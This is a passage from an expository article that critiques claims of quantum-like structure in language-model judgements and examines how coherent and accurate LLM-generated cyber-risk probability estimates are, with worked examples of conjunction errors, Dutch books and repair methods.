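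Counting any q between −0.02 and 0.02 as zero, five pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it. But swapping the letters often changed q completely:

| Question pair | q with the original letters | q with the letters swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore, honest | −0.56 | +0.92 | +0.18 |
| Blair and Brown, honest | +0.36 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

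For four of the 13 pairs, the verdict changed between "satisfied" and "violated" depending on whether "A" stood for "yes" or "no". A property of the model's opinions of Clinton and Gore shouldn't depend on how the answers are labelled.

The model was also nearly certain of most answers. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. When the model was told to answer like an average American adult in the year of the survey, seven of the eight pairs tested were still saturated. The measurements seem sound, since almost no probability went to tokens other than the answer options, and in spot checks the answers the model generated matched its token probabilities.

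Such certainty makes both tests nearly useless. If a model is certain of every answer, its two answers either match or differ, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1. A q of zero then shows only that the order didn't turn a match into a mismatch. Contextuality can't appear at all for a given set of letters, because any change from matching to differing answers requires at least one answer to flip completely, which raises the allowance for direct influence to at least 1.

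Kang found no pair that was certainly contextual. The results were inconclusive for two pairs, and for three in the run that imitated survey respondents. Kang concludes that the results don't show whether the model is quantum-like, and doesn't extend them to other models. Kang cites two other groups that applied Contextuality-by-Default to language models. One found contextuality in a task about pronouns, and the other found none in a test of business software agents.

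Survey results and a single model's probabilities also measure different things. The 0.221 in the Gallup poll is a share of many people with different opinions, while Qwen's probabilities describe one model's next token. Asking one model the same question many times measures its randomness, not differences of opinion. Kang suggests using many personas or several models, but warns that violations in opposite directions could then cancel out in the average.

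### Bell tests on ChatGPT and Gemini

The boldest claims about quantum structure in language models are based on Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly the results of separate measurements can be correlated if each result is fixed in advance. Experiments on pairs of entangled particles exceed these limits, so physicists reject theories in which each particle carries its own fixed results.

In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini a test that 81 people had taken earlier. The task is to choose a good example of "The Animal Acts". Each question combines a pair of animals, either horse and bear (A) or tiger and cat (A′), with a pair of sounds, either growls and whinnies (B) or snorts and meows (B′). Combining A and B, for example, gives the options "the horse growls", "the horse whinnies", "the bear growls"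 and "the bear whinnies".

Horse, tiger, growls and snorts count as +1, and the other words as −1. Multiplying the two numbers gives each answer a score, and E(A, B) is the average score for a combination. The inequality, named CHSH after the four physicists who proposed it, is

E(A′, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A, B′) − E(A, B) ≤ 2

The limit of 2 comes from assuming that each person has a fixed preference within each pair, written a, a′, b and b′. The sum is then a′(b + b′) + a(b′ − b). One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the sum can't exceed 2 for anyone, and neither can the average.

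| Test subject | CHSH sum |
|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 |
| ChatGPT, told to be imaginative | 2.25 |
| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 |
| Gemini, told to be imaginative | 2.12 |
| Gemini, neutral prompt | 4 |
| ChatGPT or Gemini, guided through the questions in a conversation | 4 |

In its strongest form, the argument by Aerts and colleagues is that words combine into a whole whose meaning can't be split into a separate meaning for each part, and that "entanglement" is the mathematical name for this. The argument doesn't depend on words being like particles. Because the sums exceed 2, no single joint distribution over the four choices could produce the answers. The sums exceeded this limit for people and for two different language models, so the pattern doesn't seem to be an accident of one system. Aerts and colleagues add that a condition about signals travelling between distant places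 is essential in physics but irrelevant to meaning.

They are right that no set of fixed preferences fits the data, but this is obviously because the best animal depends on which sounds are available. The shares below come from adding up the published probabilities.

| Choice | Change in the other pair of options | People | ChatGPT, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, not cat | From growls/whinnies to snorts/meows | 86% to 23% | 78% to 4% |
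| Snorts, not meows | From horse/bear to tiger/cat | 89% to 25% | 100% to 4% |
| Growls, not whinnies | From horse/bear to tiger/cat | 31% to 86% | 54% to 78% |
| Horse, not bear | From growls/whinnies to snorts/meows | 68% to 62% | 53% to 84% |

When "meows" is an option, "the cat meows" is the natural answer, and quantum theory is hardly needed to explain why the answer is the cat rather than the tiger. The proof of the limit assumed that a′ is the same number whether the sounds are B or B′. Without this assumption, a fixed list of four answers can reach the highest possible sum. "The horse whinnies", "the horse snorts", "the tiger growls" and "the cat meows" score −1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a sum of 4 because the first score is subtracted. Both models produced the same four scores in the guided conversation.

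*On selective influences, marginal selectivity, and Bell/CHSH inequalities* (Dzhafarov and Kujala, 2012) points out that satisfying the CHSH inequality is informative only if each choice has the same distribution whichever options accompany it, a condition called marginal selectivity. *A probabilistic framework for analysing the compositionality of conceptual combinations* (2013) notes that the human answers to "The Animal Acts" fail this condition. ChatGPT's answers fail it too. Contextuality-by-Default can still be applied, by raising the inequality's limit by twice the sum of the changes in the four shares. The limit becomes 5.8 for the people and 6.5 for ChatGPT with the neutral prompt. The CHSH sum can never exceed 4, so neither set of answers is contextual on this criterion.

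Aerts and colleagues have replied to the criticism of the human data by modelling the choice of animal and sound as a single entangled joint measurement. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* points out that no version of Bell's theorem rules out a classical model of a joint measurement, since a table of the observed probabilities would be one. Sums of 3.09 and 4 also exceed 2.83, the most that quantum theory allows for separate measurements on an entangled pair, so the usual quantum explanation of a Bell violation wouldn't fit them.

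Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) ran a larger Bell test in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*. They gave sentences with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", to four separate instances of the same model, each with a different persona, such as a bus driver or a sales representative. They report sums above 2 in 35.8% of 1,420 combinations of settings. A more basic problem with this test is that separate instances can't influence one another, so a real CHSH sum could exceed 2 only by chance.

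The explanation lies in how Agostino and colleagues calculate the sum. They scale the four products in each trial so that their squares add up to 1, then use four times the average square where the correlation should be. Squaring removes the difference between agreement and disagreement. The four terms must then add up to 4, so the formula reduces to

S = 4 − 2E(A, B′)

S is exactly 2 if the four products are equally large, and it rises above 2 when the product for A and B′ tends to be smaller than the rest. This explains why every model's results clustered around 2. The 35.8% measures how often one product was smaller than average, which has nothing to do with Bell's theorem.

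*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* sets three conditions for a convincing Bell test of judgement: there is good reason to treat the task as two decisions made side by side, neither decision depends on the options for the other, and the test's sum of correlations lies between 2 and 2.83. It suggests showing people a video and asking one question about the sound and one about the picture.

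Language models make this harder still. If the model makes the two choices in separate calls, neither can influence the other, but then the sum can't exceed 2 except by chance. If it makes both in one call, it reads all of the options before it chooses, so each choice can depend on everything in the prompt. Even if the percentages didn't change, the influences could cancel out on average, as in the invented version of the Clinton and Gore poll. A Bell test on text alone therefore can't rule out a classical explanation for a language model.

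### Describing, predicting and explaining

Calling a language model's judgements quantum-like may mean that quantum mathematics can describe them, that it predicts them better than other theories do, or that something inside the model follows the same mathematics. These claims need very different evidence.

A good fit shows that quantum mathematics can describe a set of answers. This claim is the easiest to support and the least informative, because a classical model that changes with each answer can always describe the same sequence. The claim can still be false for a particular kind of quantum model. Researchers can use reciprocity, the QQ equality and the repetition of earlier answers to reject the simpler quantum models.

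To test whether the quantum model predicts better, researchers would have to fix its angles and question order in advance, then compare its predictions of new answers with those of rival models that have a similar number of parameters. For language models, the rivals should include models based on random noise, arithmetic on earlier answers, repetition, and a preference for certain letters or positions. The quantum model should also still fit when the labels are changed.

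A general classical model could easily lose such a comparison, because it more or less stores the whole distribution of answers. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* accepts that a projection model which explained a large data set with very few parameters would be compelling evidence, even if a classical model was available. The QQ equality comes close to this for people, but nothing comparable exists for language models. The GPT-5 study found a resemblance to the quantum model but didn't test that model against noise combined with arithmetic, and Kang's results were too close to certainty to decide anything.

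Different processes can produce the same pattern of answers, so answers alone cannot establish a mechanism. Aerts and colleagues attribute their results to a structure of meaning in language models' vector spaces, but their only evidence is the models' choices and the words in their stories. To support the claim, researchers would have to find activations that represent "feminist" and "bank teller", and show that processing one moves the model's state towards the other by the predicted amount. They would also have to alter those activations and check that the conjunction errors grow or shrink as the angles imply. This experiment is far more practical on an open model such as Qwen, whose activations anyone can read and change, than on a person.

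## What conjunction errors mean for risk estimates stated by language models

Someone who asks a language model how likely a cyberattack is has to decide how far to trust its estimate, even without knowing why models make conjunction errors. Most attacks take several steps, and attackers often have several ways to begin, so the useful probability is usually that of a combination of events. Researchers have started to build risk models on language models' estimates.

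### Risk models filled in by simulated experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine models of how much damage attackers could do with the help of AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

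A cyberattack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the probability of a conjunction. For each step, such as getting into a network or copying files out of it, an expert estimates the chance of success given that the previous step succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Adding a step can never raise the product, so this method rules out conjunction errors.

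Nine human experts provided the estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Claude also supplied estimates for the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Small differences grow when probabilities are multiplied. If the probabilities of five steps were each 6% too high, their product would be 34% too high, and if each were 15% too high, the product would be about double what it should be. The human experts' estimates of the increase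 in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated more of the process in *Scalable Delphi*. In a Delphi study, experts give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. In their version, language models play both the experts and the mediator who writes the summary.

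Lorenz and Fritz first tested single-round panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. The panels predicted how often an AI agent had solved the tasks in a security benchmark, given the results of other agents. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty, since the ranges they gave contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases.

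Lorenz and Fritz then repeated earlier studies with human experts. In one, two human panels had differed by 16.6 points on average, and GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0 points. In the ransomware study, the panels disagreed most about quantities. In the scenario with the most capable AI, the human experts' median estimate of the number of attacking groups was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175.

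These tests compare language models with people and with known results. They don't check whether a panel's estimate for a whole attack matches the product of its estimates for the steps. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call their simulated experts "internally consistent", but they mean that the estimates differed by at most 3.6 points when the question described an AI's ability by its score on one benchmark instead of another.

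One result in the ransomware comparison comes closer to a test of coherence. Some of Claude's estimates of the attackers' success fell as the AI in the question became more capable, although the better AI could, by assumption, do everything the weaker one could. The human experts' estimates of total risk always rose with the AI's capability.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. Some participants distrusted experts simulated by language models because the approach is new and little evidence supports it. The report also warns of circularity, since language models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. But people who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce and expensive, so participants were keen to find out whether simulated experts could replace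 them.

### Five steps in a row

Suppose an attack takes five steps, and each has a probability of 0.7 once all the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Steps completed | Probability |
|---|---|
| First | 0.700 |
| First two | 0.490 |
| First three | 0.343 |
| First four | 0.240 |
| All five | 0.168 |

If a language model answers 0.35 when asked directly for the probability of the whole attack, its answer is twice the product of its own five estimates. The answer still doesn't violate the conjunction rule, because it is well below the first estimate, 0.7. The other four estimates are conditional probabilities, so they don't set an upper limit on the answer. To detect the error using the conjunction rule, a user would have to ask for the probability of the first three or four steps together, and the model might overestimate that too.

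The conjunction rule is a weak check on long chains. A model could give every five-step attack twice its correct probability and never make a conjunction error. Comparing the model's direct estimate for the whole chain with the product of its estimates for each step, given the earlier steps, is a much stricter check, because the two should be equal.

When they differ, the product isn't always the better estimate. Suppose half of all companies have weak security and half have strong security. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 at the weak companies and 0.5 at the strong ones, and the steps are independent within each group. A step taken by itself then has a 0.7 probability of success, but the product depends on what the expert is told to assume in each question.

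| Assumption in each question | Product of the five answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the other steps | 0.168 |
| The previous step succeeded | 0.230 |
| All earlier steps succeeded | 0.311 |

The last figure is correct, since (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2 = 0.311. An attacker who has completed four steps has probably found a company with weak security, which makes the fifth step easier. In this case, a direct answer of 0.35 would be much closer to the truth than 0.168.

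Murray and colleagues use the middle version, in which experts assume only that the previous step succeeded. They argue that this makes no difference, because failure at any step ruins the whole attack. That would be right if no step could succeed unless all the earlier ones had. But they also say that the order of the estimates need not match the order of the attack, so success at a later step on the list doesn't always imply success at the earlier ones.

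Two features of their method reduce the problem. All the estimates assume a particular level of AI ability, which is one of the factors the steps share. The simulation that combines the answers also draws all the steps from one expert at a time, so an expert's high estimates are combined with each other.

Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

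### Ten ways in

Attackers who can choose between several routes need only one to work. If there are ten independent routes and each has a probability of 0.05, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

A disjunction error would be an answer below 0.05, which would understate the risk at least eightfold. As with chains, a badly wrong answer can pass the check. An answer of 0.10 would pass, because the routes might overlap almost completely, but it is a quarter of the correct figure for independent routes.

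Conjunction errors make a detailed scenario look too likely, and disjunction errors make a broad category of harm look too unlikely. Someone who relied on a model that made both errors would spend too much on preventing a few vivid attacks and too little on defences that work against many kinds of attack.

Shared causes tend to raise the probability of a chain but lower the probability that at least one of several routes succeeds. Suppose each of ten routes works with probability 0.10 at half of all companies and never works at the other half. The average for each route is still 0.05, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls from 0.40 under independence to (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 2 = 0.33. Assuming independence therefore tends to make chains look too unlikely and sets of alternatives too likely.

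Leaving out routes to an outcome lowers the estimate of its probability. Murray and colleagues' formula for alternative routes omits the usual allowance for routes nobody has thought of, a simplification they acknowledge. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk models may give only lower bounds, because the models cover only some possible scenarios.

### A bet that can't lose

A standard argument for coherence treats probabilities as prices. Suppose a model gives a flood a probability of 0.20 and both a flood and an earthquake a probability of 0.30. Whether buying or selling, it should then accept $0.20 as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if there is a flood, and $0.30 as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen. An opponent who buys the first ticket from the model and sells it the second is $0.10 ahead before anything has happened.

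| Outcome | Opponent receives | Opponent pays | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Flood without an earthquake | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Flood and earthquake | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

The opponent makes at least $0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that an opponent can construct one if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a study of Jev's probabilities, also gives vulnerability to Dutch books as a reason to care about coherence.

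The contradiction matters even if nobody bets against the risk estimates. A company that acted on these two numbers would pay more for insurance against floods that come with earthquakes than for insurance against all floods.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

The guaranteed profit also measures how incoherent a set of forecasts is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used it to test models from 2024 in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, combined them into related questions and asked the model each one separately. A set of answers failed if it was at least as incoherent as giving the two parties in a two-party election 50% and 60% chances of winning.

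The table shows results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, except in the last column, which shows how closely incoherence tracked forecasting error across all the forecasters in the study. Each cell gives the results for market questions first, then for news questions.

| Check | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) lies within its bounds | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
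| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| P(A or B) lies within its bounds | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |

Checks with conditional probabilities found more failures than the bounds on a conjunction and predicted accuracy better. This fits the five-step attack, where the bounds allowed an answer twice as high as the product. The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the study compared few forecasters and better models tend to do better on everything. For example, errors on a general-knowledge test also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38.

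Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 more recent models on stock returns. They asked the models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a given range, and calculated the profit an opponent could guarantee for each dollar staked. This profit equals the largest change to any single answer when the answers are adjusted as little as possible to make them coherent. In the flood example, this profit is 0.05, because changing both answers to 0.25 removes the contradiction.

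Average incoherence was about 0.002 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the most coherent of the 15, and 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, gpt-oss-120b's incoherence rose by another 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this measure, but Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with the same number of questions, and estimates were still less coherent for the sets with richer logical connections.

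For stock returns, gpt-oss-120b's extra incoherence on joint events was only about a quarter of a percentage point, but this doesn't show that its estimates of other risks are reliable. On Jhang's character sketches, it rated conjunctions an average of 9.6 points above their unlikely conjuncts. The stock returns came with 60 days of figures and little to imagine, whereas a story about an attack may be more like the sketches. A user would have to test a model on the kind of risk in question.

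### Repairing the probabilities

A user can replace two incoherent estimates with the nearest coherent pair rather than reject them. The least-squares repair is the coherent pair that minimises the sum of the squared changes. For 0.20 and 0.30, this is 0.25 and 0.25, with a sum of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

The repair reduces the total squared error whatever happens. The squared error for each event is the square of the difference between its stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

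| Outcome | Error before repair | Error after repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Flood without an earthquake | 0.730 | 0.625 | 0.105 |
| Flood and earthquake | 1.130 | 1.125 | 0.005 |

A graph shows why, with the probability of the flood on the horizontal axis and the probability of the conjunction on the vertical axis. Coherent pairs lie on or below the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, and so do all three possible outcomes: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The original estimates lie above the diagonal. The repair moves them to the diagonal at a right angle to it, which brings them closer to every point on or below it. For an outcome on the diagonal, the reduction is exactly 0.005, by Pythagoras's theorem.

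The repair is guaranteed to reduce the error by at least half the square of the gap between the two estimates, which is only 0.0002 for a gap of 2 percentage points. If the flood and the earthquake both happen, the repair removes less than half a percent of the error.

The guarantee also covers only the sum of the two errors. If there is no flood, the error for "flood" rises from 0.040 to 0.0625, and the sum falls only because the error for the conjunction falls by more. If the correct probabilities were 0.20 for the flood and 0.05 for both events, the repaired estimates would be coherent, but the flood estimate would no longer be correct and the estimate for both events would still be five times the correct value.

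Experiments with real forecasts found similarly modest benefits. Paleka and colleagues repaired GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by generating related questions and removing the contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several methods on more than 1,500 questions. GPT-5.1 searched the news and made the original forecasts. The table shows the change in the Brier score (the average squared error) and in violations on nested events. Events are nested when one implies the other, as winning an election by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%. The implied event must be at least as probable as the event that implies it. The conjunction rule is the same requirement, because "A and B"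 implies A.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations on nested events |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train a small model to reconcile forecasts, using GPT-5.1's reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Use a language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model left some violations but improved accuracy the most. Its improvement shrank to 2.7% without access to GPT-5.1's reasoning. This makes sense because two numbers alone aren't enough to identify which one is wrong. The reasoning may show that one forecast missed an important news report, in which case adjusting both forecasts equally would be a mistake.

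### Reject, repair or check the record

One view is that users should reject incoherent estimates altogether. Two contradictory probabilities can't both be right, and Yuan and colleagues argue that directly conflicting forecasts are of little use to someone making a decision. Potash's finding that incoherent answers tend to be less accurate also supports this view.

Applied strictly, however, it would leave almost no estimates to use. Every model in these studies was incoherent to some extent, and so are people, including the professional forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman tested. It could also favor the wrong models, because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks on complementarity, rewording and the law of total probability.

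Repairing a model's estimates so that they no longer contradict each other keeps whatever information they contain and has a valid mathematical guarantee. But it also removes a warning that the estimates may be unreliable. A reader who sees a repaired estimate of 0.25 for both events can't tell that the model first rated "an earthquake and a flood" as more likely than "a flood".

Others would judge a forecaster only by its record, because coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is coherent but absurd. A few contradictions are a poor reason to discard a model that has predicted hundreds of similar events well.

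The most serious risks have no such record. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show a risk model to be valid without outcomes, but the purpose of modelling a catastrophe is to assess the risk before one happens. Lorenz and Fritz therefore look for tests that any reliable estimator must pass, such as accuracy on similar questions with known answers. These tests can show that an estimator is unreliable, but can't prove that it is reliable.

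Coherence works best as another test of this kind, with some allowance for noise. Where a record of accuracy exists, it should count for more than coherence, and a large contradiction is a reason to investigate the estimates before rejecting or repairing them. The size of the problem also matters. An error that doubles an attack's probability of success doubles the expected damage, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 disagree about the number of attackers by enough to change the expected damage more than sixfold.

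### An order of checks

A risk estimate needs clearly defined events. According to the experts' worksheet in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The experts then had to estimate the average ransom. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. A risk model that multiplied $165,000 by the 30% again would use $49,500.

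Discussion made this worse for Claude Opus 4.1. The only simulated expert that started from the higher figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after reading the panel's average. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

Users should define joint events just as carefully. Let A be "an intruder gets into the hospital's network in 2027" and B be "staff lose access to patient records for a whole day in 2027". The user should state whether "A and B" includes the case where an intruder gets in but a power cut causes the loss of access.

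Users are more likely to find contradictions in a model's estimates if they ask for each estimate separately and in several wordings. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, gpt-oss-120b's incoherence almost disappeared. That is useful for producing a final set of numbers, but it hides the contradictions. Changing the wording is a better test than repeating the same prompt, which may reveal little because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

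The prompt should also leave out irrelevant details. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the model's forecasts less coherent.

Estimates vary more between models than between expert roles simulated by the same model. In the first round of the ransomware study, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question, while the same expert running on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between experts fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Close agreement within a simulated panel is therefore weak evidence that its estimate is right.

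**Test the bounds and the conditionals.** Suppose a model's average answers about the hospital are as follows.

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| A (intruder) | 0.40 |
| B (records unavailable) | 0.25 |
| B, given A | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.20 |
| A and not B | 0.28 |

The estimate for the conjunction, 0.20, is lower than the estimates for both conjuncts, so it satisfies the conjunction rule. But the answers for A and "B, given A" imply that the conjunction should be 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. On Potash's log-odds scale the residual is 0.61, large enough to suggest an error. The last answer, 0.28, helps to locate it. Added to 0.12, it gives the 0.40 estimated for A, but added to 0.20 it gives 0.48. Three of the answers are therefore consistent with one another, and the direct estimate of the conjunction is inconsistent with them.

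The estimate that disagrees with the others may still be the best one, so the user should read the model's reasons. For example, the direct answer may have included attacks on the company that stores the hospital's records, while the answer for A counted only intrusions into the hospital's own network. The user would then have to decide which event matters, rewrite the questions and ask again. If the reasons don't explain the disagreement, it is more honest to report a range from 0.12 to 0.20 than to adjust the estimates to make them consistent and report a single number.

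Checking estimates for coherence cannot show whether they match actual outcomes. Suppose the new answers are 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B given A, and 0.12 for both, which are coherent because 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. The user then finds records for 200 similar hospitals over the past year. Intruders got into 30 of them (a rate of 0.15), and 4 of those also lost access to their records for a day (a joint rate of 0.02). Unless this hospital is unusually exposed, the model's estimate of the joint risk is about six times too high.

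Checking probability estimates for rare events takes many records. If each hospital has a 2% chance of an incident in a given year, the chance that 50 hospitals will have none that year is 36%, compared with 61% if the probability is 1%. A year without an incident at 50 hospitals is therefore only weak evidence about which estimate is right, even though one is twice the other.
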